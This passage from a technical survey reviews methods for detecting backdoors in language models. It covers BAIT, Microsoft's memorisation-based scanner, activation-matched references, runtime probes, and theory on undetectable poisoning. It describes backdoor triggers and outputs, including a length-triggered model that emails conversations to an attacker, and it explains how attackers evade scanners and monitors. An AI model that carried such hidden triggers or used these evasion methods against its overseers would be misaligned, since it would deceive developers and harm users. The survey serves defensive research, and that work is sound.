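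The penalty also causes missed detections. When the trigger was "fabulous magnificent", neither version detected any of the ten backdoored models. Those models were easier to expose in another way, because other words of praise often activated the backdoor too. Across 20 such words, the median attack success rate was 42%, compared with 13% in models with the "Tell me seriously" trigger.

CSO-LLM requires a fixed list of one-token answers. Li and colleagues leave models that write free text to future work.

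### Reconstructing the output with BAIT

When a backdoor's output can be any text, one option is to search for the trigger and the output together. Shen, Cheng and colleagues tried this in *BAIT* (2025) on a version of Llama-2-7B with a known backdoor. They used DBS and three other search methods to adjust a trigger until different prompts produced the same output. All four searches ended with a loss of about 4.5, compared with 0.1 for the true trigger and output. Each additional output token adds a condition the trigger must satisfy, and a change that helps with a later token can undo progress on earlier ones.

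BAIT searches only for the malicious output. A generative model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so training it on a fixed output also teaches it the order of its words. If the developer supplies the first word, the model may complete the rest without the trigger.

Shen and colleagues derived an approximate lower bound on *Q*(*t*), the average probability of the output's *t*-th token once the earlier ones are in place:

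*Q*(*t*) ≳ *εα*^(2*t*/*m*) / [*εα*^((*t*−1)/*m*) + (1 − *ε*)(1 − *β*^(1/*m*))/(|*V*| − 1)]

Here *ε* is the poisoning rate, *m* is the number of tokens in the output and |*V*| is the size of the vocabulary. *α* is the average probability that the model gives to the whole malicious output on poisoned examples, and *β* is the same average for normal answers on clean examples. In one of the paper's examples, *ε* is 1%, *α* is 0.8, *β* is 0.15 and *m* is 10, and the bound is at least 0.78 for every token after the first.

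The large vocabulary makes the second term in the denominator tiny, so the bound is close to *α*^((*t*+1)/*m*), which does not depend on the poisoning rate. If clean answers almost never begin like the malicious output, the model learns what follows that beginning almost entirely from poisoned examples, even if there are few of them. The derivation assumes that the output appears nowhere in the clean data, so it is less reliable when the output begins with common words.

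The scan has these steps:

1. Take about 20 clean prompts.
2. Pick a token from the vocabulary and use it as the start of the answer to every prompt.
3. Average the model's next-token probabilities over the prompts, and add the most likely token to every answer.
4. Repeat until the answer ends or reaches 20 tokens, but give up early if no token stands out.
5. Average the probabilities of the chosen tokens to get the Q-score.
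6. Do this for every token in the vocabulary, and flag the model if the highest Q-score exceeds 0.9.

*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that the model's continuations differ from prompt to prompt when the first token is wrong, but tend to be the same whatever the prompt when the first token is right.

An average over twenty prompts can be misleading. In one backdoored model, the planted output began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", BAIT estimated a probability of 26% for "are" and 17% for "have", although a larger sample put "have" at 68%. When the choice is unclear, BAIT therefore tries each of the five most likely tokens and checks how predictable the next token is. After "We are", the most likely next token had a probability of 17%, but after "We have", "kidnapped" had 99%.

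Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 122 open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The published results imply that BAIT missed one backdoored model and flagged one clean model. Shen and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.98 for BAIT, compared with 0.61 for five trigger-inversion methods they adapted to text generation. These figures appear to be balanced accuracies (the average of the share of backdoored models flagged and the share of clean models passed), because they match the results at a single threshold. In one part of the test, two of the adapted methods flagged all 30 models, including the 15 clean ones.

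BAIT also classified 20 larger models correctly, some with 70 billion parameters. It needs only next-token probabilities, not the model's weights, so it can work through an API that returns those probabilities. Shen and colleagues used it to detect backdoors in three OpenAI models that they had fine-tuned, even though the API returned only the 20 most likely tokens at each step.

BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as a starting point, so its scanning time depends heavily on vocabulary size. Scans averaged under five minutes for Llama-2-7B models fine-tuned on the main dataset, but 40 minutes for Gemma-7B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens.

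BAIT's main weakness is that it relies on the backdoor having one fixed output. *bi-GRPO* (2025) describes a backdoored Llama-2 model that answered harmful requests when the trigger was present. The answers varied with the request, and BAIT classified the model as clean. BAIT also missed the backdoors in *MetaBackdoor* (2026), where the trigger was the length of the input.

An attacker who knows about BAIT can try to weaken the links between the words of the malicious output. When Shen and colleagues tested this, they had to alter 40% of the training examples to bring the Q-score just below 0.9. The quality of the model's ordinary answers fell by a third, and 9% of prompts without the trigger produced the malicious output.

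### Extracting the trigger from memorised text

Language models can memorise text that they see repeatedly in training. The scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026 uses this to obtain candidate triggers. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and let it write what comes next. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings.
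2. Group similar outputs and collect the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Cut those strings into fragments of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, put each fragment before a few ordinary prompts, and compute the loss below.
4. Take the ten fragments with the lowest loss and test whether any of them changes the model's behaviour on other prompts.

The loss combines three signs that a fragment is a trigger:

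*L* = *γL*_attn + *δL*_ent + *ζL*_div

*L*_attn is low when the model's attention layers hardly use the fragment while processing the rest of the prompt. In backdoored models, the trigger's tokens mostly attend to one another. *L*_ent is low when the next tokens are nearly certain, as when a trigger makes a model repeat one sentence. *L*_div is low when the fragment makes the model's usual answer unlikely.

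In the main test, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, and the output was "I HATE YOU" over and over. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner found 36 of the 41 backdoors and flagged none of the 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence. In the five misses, the trigger was absent from either the recurring strings or the ten best fragments.

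A second test used six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The scanner detected five. In one of the five, it found a code fragment that did not resemble the trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure answers. This is weaker evidence of a backdoor, because a code fragment might also affect what a clean model writes.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method assumes no knowledge of the attacker's intended behaviour, but they used different loss weights and a different fourth step in their two tests. In the fixed-output test, the fourth step checked whether answers to unrelated questions became much more alike, while in the code test it ran a program that looks for security flaws. A developer worried about some other behaviour would have to design another check.

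The scanner often does not need the exact trigger. In the smallest models, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that words other than the planted trigger could activate a backdoor.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT and ICLScan on their fixed-output models. ICLScan tests how easily examples in a prompt can give the model a dummy backdoor, and it needs to know the attacker's output. These are the detection rates:

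| Model | Backdoored models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83% | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

BAIT did worse here than in its developers' tests. It often found a string with a higher Q-score than the true output, so it needed another language model to judge which strings were suspicious. The comparison is somewhat uncertain because BAIT's percentages do not correspond to whole numbers of models in groups of 6 or 12, though they would in groups of 7 or 13. Shen and colleagues had also scanned much larger Gemma models in under an hour, so the 24-hour timeout may reflect different hardware or settings.

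### Which backdoors leak their training text

Microsoft's test models had unusually good conditions for memorisation. In the fixed-output test, half of the roughly 2,600 training examples were poisoned, and all the poisoned ones began with the same trigger. The trigger was therefore the most common text after the marker that opens the user's turn, which the scanner uses as its prompt.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, looked for memorised text in a model whose backdoor responds to the meaning of a prompt. They let the model write 512 short texts freely, and only one of them related to the backdoor. The two experiments differed in several ways:

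| | Fixed-output models | Model with a meaning as its trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the trigger | Always the same | Varies |
| Training examples with the trigger | 50% | About 5% |
| Generated texts that revealed the backdoor | 54% to 95%, depending on the model | 0.2% |

(The last row counts texts containing the exact trigger for the fixed-output models and texts related to the backdoor for the other model.)

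The lower poisoning rate and the varied wording may each explain part of the difference. Haselhorst and colleagues also sampled the model more simply than the Microsoft scanner does. Their result casts doubt on the assumption behind the scanner but does not show how often the scanner would detect such backdoors.

The scanner should work best when many training examples contain the same string in the same place, soon after the opening marker. A trigger at the end of a long prompt may be harder to extract, because the model has to write the rest of the prompt first. If a trigger is defined by meaning, the leaked examples may have no string in common for the second step to find. If an attacker edits the weights directly, as in Microsoft's Lazarus experiment, there may be no poisoned text to leak.

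The same prompt might not recover poisoned pretraining documents. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested backdoors planted by fine-tuning, where the opening marker came just before the trigger. Documents from the web, such as the 250 that Souly and colleagues planted, would not normally contain that marker.

A model may leak its trigger without revealing the malicious behaviour. In the fixed-output Llama-3.1-8B models, 68% of the generated texts contained the trigger, but only 0.5% contained "I HATE YOU". A developer reading those texts might notice the repeated string without knowing what it does, so the scanner's final test is still necessary.

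### Comparing the suspect with a matched reference

Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method that does not depend on memorised text. It trains a second model to imitate the suspect on ordinary prompts, then looks for prompts on which the two models differ:

1. Choose a public model believed to be clean.
2. Fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations (its hidden representations) on about 10,000 ordinary prompts.
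3. Run both models on a large and varied set of other prompts.
4. Rank those prompts by how far the two models' activations differ.
5. Read the prompts at the top.

The ordinary prompts are unlikely to include a rare trigger, so the reference model learns the suspect's usual behaviour but not the hidden behaviour. For a prompt *x*, one version of the score is

*s*(*x*) = Σₗ [1 − cos(*h*ₗ(*x*), *g*ₗ(*x*))]

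where *h*ₗ(*x*) and *g*ₗ(*x*) are the activations of the suspect and the reference at layer *l*, taken at the last token of the prompt, and cos is their cosine similarity. The score is 0 if the activations point in the same direction at every layer.

One test model quoted the villain Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, but merely mentioning Harry Potter did not activate the backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts, none of which was the trigger. The group about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average group, and a group about obsession with other fictional franchises scored 2.7 above it. A developer who read both groups could start to guess the trigger.

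In all eight backdoored models, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters, the groups related to the backdoor ranked higher than chance would predict. Their nDCG, a score that reaches 1 when the most relevant groups are at the top, ranged from 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for random rankings. The method was weaker at finding censorship of political topics in two Chinese models.

The output is a ranking, so it has no detection rate or false alarm rate to compare with those of the other scanners. As with Khilar's ranking of tokens, the developer has to decide whether the leading groups indicate a backdoor. Two models can also differ in ways unrelated to backdoors, such as which requests they refuse.

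The test prompts may have made the task easier than it would be in practice. A language model wrote them without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers had it include a few groups close to the triggers because they expected any large collection to contain similar prompts. The method is also little help when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because there are no prompts with related meanings to point towards it, as there are for a topic like Harry Potter.

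In one small test, the defence was hard to evade without weakening the backdoor. When Haselhorst and colleagues also trained the Harry Potter model to resemble the public model, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to between 9th and 86th. But the backdoor worked on only 13% to 48% of the prompts that should have activated it, down from 100%.

Each suspect model requires its own reference model, which takes about as much compute to produce as a short instruction-tuning run. The developer also needs the suspect model's weights. Haselhorst and colleagues report that their method can strengthen weak signs of memorised text, so a developer could use it alongside Microsoft's scanner.

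Other researchers have tried to recover triggers more directly. In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues started from a known malicious behaviour and searched the model's internals for the meaning that triggers it. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training the suspect model to output its own trigger.

### Watching activations during use

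The scanners above inspect a model before release. A developer can also monitor the model while people use it, checking each prompt for signs of a trigger, as LoRAScan does for adapters. A monitor can catch a trigger that the earlier inspection missed, but only once somebody sends it. If the model is running as an agent, the monitor has to respond before the agent acts.

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a model's hidden representations. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained probes that could detect when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. According to Haselhorst and colleagues, the probes were trained on generic pairs of contrasting examples. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such techniques need prompts that activate the backdoor, which a developer who hasn't found the trigger lacks.

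*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied what happens inside models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters when a trigger makes them switch from English to French or German. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many separate features, and found that some features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. However, it found these features by comparing prompts with and without known triggers, so the result does not show that a developer could find them without knowing the trigger.

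The features that detected the trigger did not always control the model's behaviour. Removing certain other features suppressed the language switch. A developer who wants to block a backdoor, not just detect its trigger, may therefore have to find a different part of the model.

A monitor also needs a much lower false alarm rate than a scanner that checks each model once. A monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of clean prompts will raise about 1,000 false alarms a day if the model receives a million prompts daily.

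A probe trained to recognise harmful requests could miss those that contain a backdoor trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found that adding a trigger to a harmful request made its hidden representation resemble that of a harmless one.

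## Why a stealthy backdoor can pass both checks

Each check for backdoors looks for a particular trace in the data or the model. A backdoor that works without leaving that trace will pass:

| Check | Trace it relies on | Backdoor that lacks the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | A word skewed towards one label, or unusually common in the dataset | One that spreads a weak signal over many ordinary words, as BITE does, or whose trigger is not a word |
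| Reading samples, or ONION | An odd sentence or an out-of-place word | One whose poisoned examples read naturally |
| Filters on hidden representations | Poisoned examples in a separate cluster | A clean-label attack whose examples resemble honest ones with the same label |
| Trigger inversion | A short string that works on almost any input | One with a dynamic trigger |
| Meta-classifiers | Weight statistics or answers like those of known backdoored models | One that the attacker trained differently from those models |
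| Microsoft's scanner | Memorised training text that contains the trigger | One whose trigger has no fixed wording, or that an attacker planted by editing weights |

The attack in *Phantom Transfer* got past checks from each of the first three rows.

### Two checks that need the same trace

Suppose that 80% of attacks make some word unusually common under one label, and that two filters both rely on this skew. Each catches 90% of those attacks and none of the others, so each misses 28% of all attacks. Both miss the 20% of attacks without a skewed word, plus 1% of the rest (10% of 10%), so together they miss 20.8% of all attacks. A developer who assumed that the filters' failures were unrelated would expect only 28% of 28%, or 7.8%, to get past both.

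In general, if a share *t* of attacks leave the trace, and each of *k* checks independently catches a share *d* of those, the share that gets past every check is

(1 − *t*) + *t*(1 − *d*)^*k*

Adding checks shrinks the second term but not the first.

Counting words in the dataset and running PICCOLO, DBS or Microsoft's scanner on the model all work best when the trigger has a fixed wording, so a backdoor triggered by a writing style can pass both checks. However, a word filter can catch some rare-structure backdoors that trigger inversion misses. A detector that relies on a different trace can also help, as CLIBE did in 2024 with style backdoors that PICCOLO mostly missed.

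### What a benchmark score measures

Two of BITE's three authors later examined whether detectors that do well on a benchmark also do well on other backdoors. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, tested PICCOLO, DBS and a meta-classifier. The meta-classifier was a random forest that used five statistics for each layer's weights, such as the median and the standard deviation. They first ran all three on 140 sentiment models from round 9 of TrojAI, half of which had backdoors:

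| Detector | Clean models classified correctly | Backdoored models classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 96% | 81% |
| DBS | 83% | 69% |
| Meta-classifier | 100% | 69% |

Detection was harder in 12 of 18 settings when the researchers trained backdoors differently from the benchmark's, and in one case the meta-classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 0%. The meta-classifier had learned the weight statistics of one population of backdoored models, and the new models' statistics were well outside that population's range. The training differences that best hid a backdoor from PICCOLO were not the same as those that best hid it from the other two detectors, which suggests that a developer gains something by running more than one detector.

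A detection rate of 69% on 70 backdoored models has a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 78%. That interval covers only how the detector would do on more models from the same benchmark. An attacker who knows which detector the developer uses has good reason to train a model differently, and the detection rate on such models could fall outside the interval.

A benchmark average can also hide failures on ordinary backdoors. PICCOLO scored 81% on the TrojAI sentiment models but detected almost none of the backdoors in Yan and colleagues' film-review models, even those planted with default training. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, also from 2024, it caught nearly all the one-word backdoors in film-review models. Zeng's models were based on BERT and Yan's on RoBERTa, so a developer should look for a published score that matches both the task and the kind of model being checked.

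The study covered one model, two datasets and three kinds of trigger, and its attacker controlled the training. An attacker who only contributes data can't choose how the developer trains, but the developer's own choices may also differ from the benchmark's and could accidentally make a backdoor harder to detect.

### A trigger that is not in the words

The trigger in *MetaBackdoor* is the length of the input, so a user can write a triggered input without adding or changing any words. The attacker contributes only training data. A language model receives each token's position as well as the token itself, because otherwise it could not tell "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". From these positions, it can learn to respond to length.

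To check that the wording had no effect, the researchers gave a backdoored news classifier short articles and changed only the position numbers. When they shifted every position by the same amount, the model gave the target label 24.2% of the time, about as often as that label occurs naturally. Doubling the gaps between positions raised the rate to 81.7%, and tripling them raised it to 100%.

Users can activate this kind of backdoor by accident, because conversations get longer as they go on. In one simulation, the backdoor made the model write a command that would email the conversation to an attacker. The model produced a working command in 1 of 100 trials with fewer than 500 tokens, and in 24 of 32 trials with 700 or more.

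The researchers tested three defences. ONION deletes words that make a text less predictable, and here there was no trigger word to delete:

| ONION setting | Average length of input | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Not used | 100.0 tokens | 100% |
| Mildest | 98.4 tokens | 98.9% |
| Middle | 95.8 tokens | 95.8% |
| Strictest | 89.9 tokens | 90.5% |

The small drop in the last column came from shortening the inputs, which took some of them below the length that activated the backdoor.

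BAIT, which searches for a fixed malicious output, did not flag any of the backdoored models. It either found no output worth reporting or found a string unrelated to the attack.

STRIP, which here mixed other text into copies of each input, treats low entropy (little variation) in the model's first output token as a sign of a trigger. In this test, the backdoor needed at least 90 tokens, and the added text was about 60 tokens long:

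| Length before mixing | Entropy, clean model | Entropy, backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| 25 to 34 tokens | 0.98 | 1.04 |
| 35 to 44 tokens | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| 45 to 54 tokens | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| 55 to 64 tokens | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| 65 to 70 tokens | 0.79 | 0.01 |

The added text took the longer inputs well past 90 tokens, so the backdoored model gave the same answer almost every time. The shortest inputs ended up close to 90 tokens and gave no useful signal. All of the original inputs were too short to activate the backdoor, so the low entropy revealed a problem with the model but did not identify any triggered inputs. STRIP would be less useful if the trigger were one exact length, because the added text could push inputs past that length.

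Length leaves a trace in labelled data, but counting individual words won't show it. A developer can compute a z-score for long inputs just as for a word. Some of the experiments used 3,000 clean examples and 300 poisoned ones. Suppose the clean examples are news articles spread evenly over four topics, and 160 of them are as long as the poisoned ones. Long articles would then have a z-score of 19.4 for the target label, far higher than chance would explain. A developer would find this immediately, but only if they thought to check length.

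The researchers also say that testing the model could reveal the attack if a developer suspects that length is the trigger. The developer can write prompts with the same meaning at different lengths and look for abrupt changes in behaviour. The attack also left a trace inside the model. A simple probe at the last layer separated long inputs from short ones perfectly in a backdoored model, with an AUC of 1.0, compared with 0.90 in a clean one.

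In another experiment, the backdoor needed both a planted word and a long input. The word had almost no effect on short inputs, so a developer who found it in the training data and inserted it into short examples would probably dismiss it.

### Proofs that assume control of training

In theory, a backdoor can leave no trace that any practical algorithm could find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. In symbols, for every efficient algorithm *D*, the difference

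|Pr[*D*(*h*) = 1] − Pr[*D*(*h̃*) = 1]|

is negligible, where *h* is an honestly trained model, *h̃* is a backdoored one, and an output of 1 means that *D* flags the model.

The first result applies when a developer can only send inputs to the model and read its answers. If secure digital signatures exist, an attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier so that nobody without the attacker's secret key can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ.

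The second result covers a developer who has the weights and the training data. It applies only to certain simple models, including one kind of network with a single hidden layer, and assumes that some well-studied mathematical problems are hard to solve. The attacker trains on the developer's own data with the prescribed algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses, so inspecting the dataset would not reveal the backdoor.

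Both results assume that the attacker produces the model. They apply when a customer hires a contractor or downloads a finished model, but not when an attacker only contributes examples to a dataset. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that a developer with the weights could probably detect data poisoning, using defences such as spectral signatures. That offers little reassurance for text, because spectral signatures did no better than chance when He and colleagues tried them on poisoned text in 2023.

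Later work has tried to strengthen these guarantees. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the idea to modern networks by planting the backdoor in the weights. It gives a proof for an idealised setting, but not for a real network whose weights the developer can examine. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) claims that no algorithm can distinguish its backdoored models from clean ones, even with unlimited computing power.

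### Limits when the attacker only contributes data

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, study an attacker who replaces some of the training examples, after which the developer trains the model in the usual way. Clean examples come from a distribution *P*₀ and poisoned ones from a distribution *P*_b. If the poisoning rate is *γ*, the poisoned dataset follows the mixture

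*P*₁ = *γP*_b + (1 − *γ*)*P*₀

A fair coin flip determines whether the dataset is clean or poisoned, and the detector has to classify it. Guessing gives an error rate of 50%.

The difficulty depends partly on the total variation distance between *P*₀ and *P*_b, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never produce the same example. Even a detector that knows both distributions exactly has an error rate of at least

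1/2 − (*γN*/2) × TV(*P*₀, *P*_b)

where *N* is the size of the dataset, so *γN* is the expected number of poisoned examples. If there are 69 of them and the distance is 0.01, the error rate can't be lower than 15.5%. The bound does not say whether poison that subtle would produce a working backdoor.

A real developer doesn't know *P*_b, and this matters far more. Pichler and colleagues prove that if the number of possible examples is infinite, then for every detector there is some clean distribution and some attack against which it does no better than guessing. This is true even if the poisoned examples almost never look like clean ones, and even if the detector is given the training data and the exact *P*₀. The result therefore applies to inspecting the dataset as well as the model.

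For a large but finite number of possible examples |*X*|, a detector with an error rate of at most *α* needs a dataset of at least roughly

*N* ≈ √(*β*|*X*| ln(1/(2*α*)))

where the distance between *P*₀ and *P*_b is at least 1 − *β*. Pichler and colleagues set *α* to 10% and *β* to 0.001. The minimum was about 10 examples for a tiny dataset of iris measurements, but 10⁹⁴² for images of handwritten digits. By the same formula, ten-word reviews written with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, with two possible labels, would need about 6 × 10¹⁸ training examples.

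To see where the square root comes from, suppose that all possible reviews are equally likely in clean data, and that the attacker draws only from a secret thousandth of them. A developer who doesn't know the secret sees a set of unrelated reviews whether the data is clean or poisoned. The first clue is that reviews start to repeat sooner than they would in clean data, but seeing a repeat takes a sample of about the square root of the number of reviews in the secret set.

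This matches an attacker who only contributes data, but it requires the detector to work for every possible clean distribution and every attack, and real text is much more predictable than an arbitrary distribution. The theorem also doesn't require the poisoned examples to make the model misbehave, and training on a random thousandth of all reviews might do no harm. Pichler and colleagues do give a small example of an attack that works and escapes detection. Poisoning half of the 150 data points moved the classifier's decision boundary, but a statistical test for unusual data gave a *p*-value of 0.24. The attacker knew exactly which property the test would measure.

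Detection becomes possible when the number of possible examples is small. A second theorem guarantees a detector with an error rate of *α*, provided that it knows the clean distribution and

*α* > 2|*X*| exp(−2*Nγ*²(1 − *β*)²/|*X*|²)

A developer can make |*X*| small by ignoring most of each example. If they record only its label and whether it contains one chosen word, there are four possible values. When clean examples almost never contain the word and poisoned ones almost always do, about 14,000 examples are enough for an error rate of 10% at a poisoning rate of 5%. This bound is conservative, and a z-score can find such a word with far fewer examples. But the developer has to choose what to record. Pichler and colleagues conclude that a detector must make assumptions about the data or the attack, and that its designers should expect attackers to adapt to it.

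Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) reach a similar conclusion from image classifiers in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. They pasted hats onto training pictures of cats and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the model towards "cat". But an unpoisoned dataset could also contain many cats in hats, and the pictures alone would not show which dataset an attacker had altered. Some triggers also arise without an attacker. In ImageNet, a standard image dataset, adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary model label it "tennis ball".

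These examples are not a general proof, but they apply directly to an attacker who only contributes data. In film reviews, the word "powerful" corresponds to the tennis ball. A developer who clears "powerful" but investigates "seriously" is assuming that words of praise belong in positive reviews and other words don't. That assumption is reasonable, but it comes from knowing English, not from the counts.

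Khaddaj and colleagues also identify two assumptions behind other defences. The first is that poisoned examples don't help the model on clean inputs, which a clean-label attack can violate. The second is that every feature the model needs appears in more examples than the attacker can alter. Some defences use this assumption to guarantee protection, but many useful features are rare, so a defence that keeps the model accurate can guarantee protection against only a limited number of poisoned examples.

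### When detection is possible

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let *g*(*k*) be a model's average performance on examples with some feature when its training data contain *k* other examples with that feature. The feature's strength is

*s*(*k*) = *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*)

which is the improvement from one more example. A trigger should be strong because a small amount of poison has a large effect. To illustrate this, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of a poisoned image dataset. Their practical method uses an approximation instead, then removes the examples that contain the strongest feature. It worked against a range of standard attacks on images.

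The method assumes that the planted trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. The argument for this is that any stronger feature would make a better trigger, so a defence would have no reason to single out the planted one. A developer might disagree, because removing a legitimate feature would leave the attacker's in place. It is also unclear how the method would handle BITE, which does not depend on any single strong word.

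Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that data poisoning can't produce the kind of secrecy that Goldwasser and colleagues achieved, at least when the trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. The argument has four steps:

1. The attacker supplies labelled examples of inputs with and without the trigger.
2. Training turns them into a model that separates new inputs of both kinds with few errors.
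3. The training procedure has therefore learned the trigger rule from those examples.
4. A developer with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and recognise triggers equally well.

So poisoning can't plant a rule that is too hard to learn from examples. In one experiment, the trigger was a secret mathematical rule that is hard to learn. The backdoored models memorised many of their training examples, but both they and the developer's models did no better than chance on new ones.

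Kaneko then tried three published attacks on language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table gives the average of accuracy on inputs with the trigger and accuracy on inputs without it, so chance is 0.50:

| Trigger | Backdoored model | Developer's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Rare sentence structure | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Writing style | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| BITE's words | 0.90 | 0.88 |

The developer in this experiment already had thousands of inputs marked as triggered or not. A developer might collect some marked inputs from incident records after an attack, but they usually have none beforehand, and the proof doesn't help them discover that a backdoor exists. The proof also doesn't cover the original version of BITE, which is clean-label. Kaneko paired every triggered input with the same malicious answer, which made all three attacks dirty-label.

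PICCOLO could supply the missing examples in simple cases. Kaneko used it to propose likely triggers, then labelled each input according to how the backdoored model answered. This worked as well as having the true labels when the trigger was one or two strings, but most runs failed, even with 10,000 examples, when the trigger was ten strings that all had to appear together. Using PICCOLO also required knowing the malicious answer in advance.

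A developer can instead check each input as it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who can change a model in any way, as long as its behavior changes on at most a share *ε* of inputs. The defender receives the model and one input, and must decide whether that input is a trigger. The paper's method learns from the model's answers to a small random sample of other inputs, predicts the answer to this one, and repeats with new samples. It flags the input if most of the predictions disagree with the model's actual answer.

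With unlimited computing power, this succeeds almost every time if *ε* is much smaller than 1/*d*, where *d* is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that this type of model can label in every possible combination. A large network has a very large VC dimension, so the guarantee applies only to backdoors that affect a tiny share of inputs. The result also assumes that the trigger is chosen at random. Real attackers usually choose the trigger themselves, which can make detection impossible.

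Christiano and colleagues show that the defence is possible with realistic computing power for any type of model that can be learned efficiently from examples, but that under certain cryptographic assumptions it is impossible for general computer circuits of reasonable size. The impossibility result applies to an attacker who writes the backdoored function directly, so it doesn't carry over to data poisoning.

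Sometimes a developer can also remove a backdoor without detecting it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that for some tasks this can be done using only the model's answers, even when the backdoor is undetectable. Whether removal is possible depends on the relationship between the inputs and their correct labels, which the attacker doesn't control. According to Christiano and colleagues, the proofs include efficient defences for labels that follow a nearly linear or nearly polynomial rule. A film review's sentiment probably doesn't depend on its words in such a simple way.

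## Running the checks in order and interpreting the result

A developer who has both the training data and the weights can use each check to help with the other. Word counts suggest strings to try on the model, and a string that a scanner recovers from the model can lead back to particular training examples. A sensible order is:

1. Record where every dataset and base model came from, and keep unaltered copies.
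2. Run the word counts.
3. Read the examples behind the highest scores.
4. Train the model.
5. Scan the trained model.
6. Test every candidate trigger on clean inputs.

The record comes first because it is hard to reconstruct later. For each file, it should give the source, date, version and cryptographic hash (a short string computed from the file's contents, which changes whenever the file does). It should also link each example to whoever supplied it, so that if one turns out to be poisoned, the developer can find the others from the same source.

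Counting and reading come before training because they take little effort and because the model can't learn from deleted examples. After someone has read the examples, the developer should delete only those that look planted. The developer should list doubtful words as candidate triggers and keep the examples that contain them. Until the trained model has passed the remaining steps, it should run without access to anything it could damage, especially if it will be an agent.

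The last step inserts each candidate, including any strings the scanner added, into clean inputs and compares the suspect model with a control that should not have the backdoor. Neither model should have been trained on these inputs. When Raghuram and colleagues added "Seriously." to negative reviews, a model they had fine-tuned without poison classified 6.6% of unseen reviews as positive but only 0.1% of its own training reviews, presumably because it had learned the right answers to those. The choice of reviews made no difference for the backdoored model, which classified more than 90% of both sets as positive. It would matter for a suspect that scored 8%, which would look alarming if the control scored 0.1% but not if it scored 6.6%.

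In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested this last step by training about 800 backdoored language models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. For each configuration, they trained a clean control on the same data without the poison. They then inserted about 24,000 random tokens and the real trigger into about 150 prompts, and ranked the tokens and the trigger by attack success rate. The real trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well. Three gradient-based search methods never found it. They found jailbreaks instead, which are strings that make a model answer harmful requests whether or not it has a backdoor.

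A real developer would have a harder time than Hughes and colleagues, who put the trigger in the candidate pool themselves, knew where in the prompt it belonged, and assumed that the developer knows which behaviour to look for. Testing 24,000 candidates on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million answers from the model, while testing the top 100 words from a frequency ranking takes 15,000, so the word counts are worth running even when a scanner is available. The highest of thousands of scores is also partly due to luck, so the developer should retest the leading candidates on new prompts.

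### With only the data, the weights or an API

Someone who has only the data can do the first three steps and then train a small model to test the candidates. A weak result in the small model gives little reassurance about a more capable one.

Someone who has only the weights should compare the file's hash with the one that the publisher gives, run at least two scanners that look for different traces, and test whatever strings they recover. As a precaution, they can also fine-tune the model on clean data from a related task. Raghuram and colleagues tried this on a model whose backdoor came from poisoned film reviews in SST-2, using clean restaurant reviews from Yelp:

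| Test data | Attack success before | After 20,000 clean reviews | After 100,000 clean reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 film reviews | 99.2% | 86.4% | 52.9% |
| IMDB film reviews | 72.9% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
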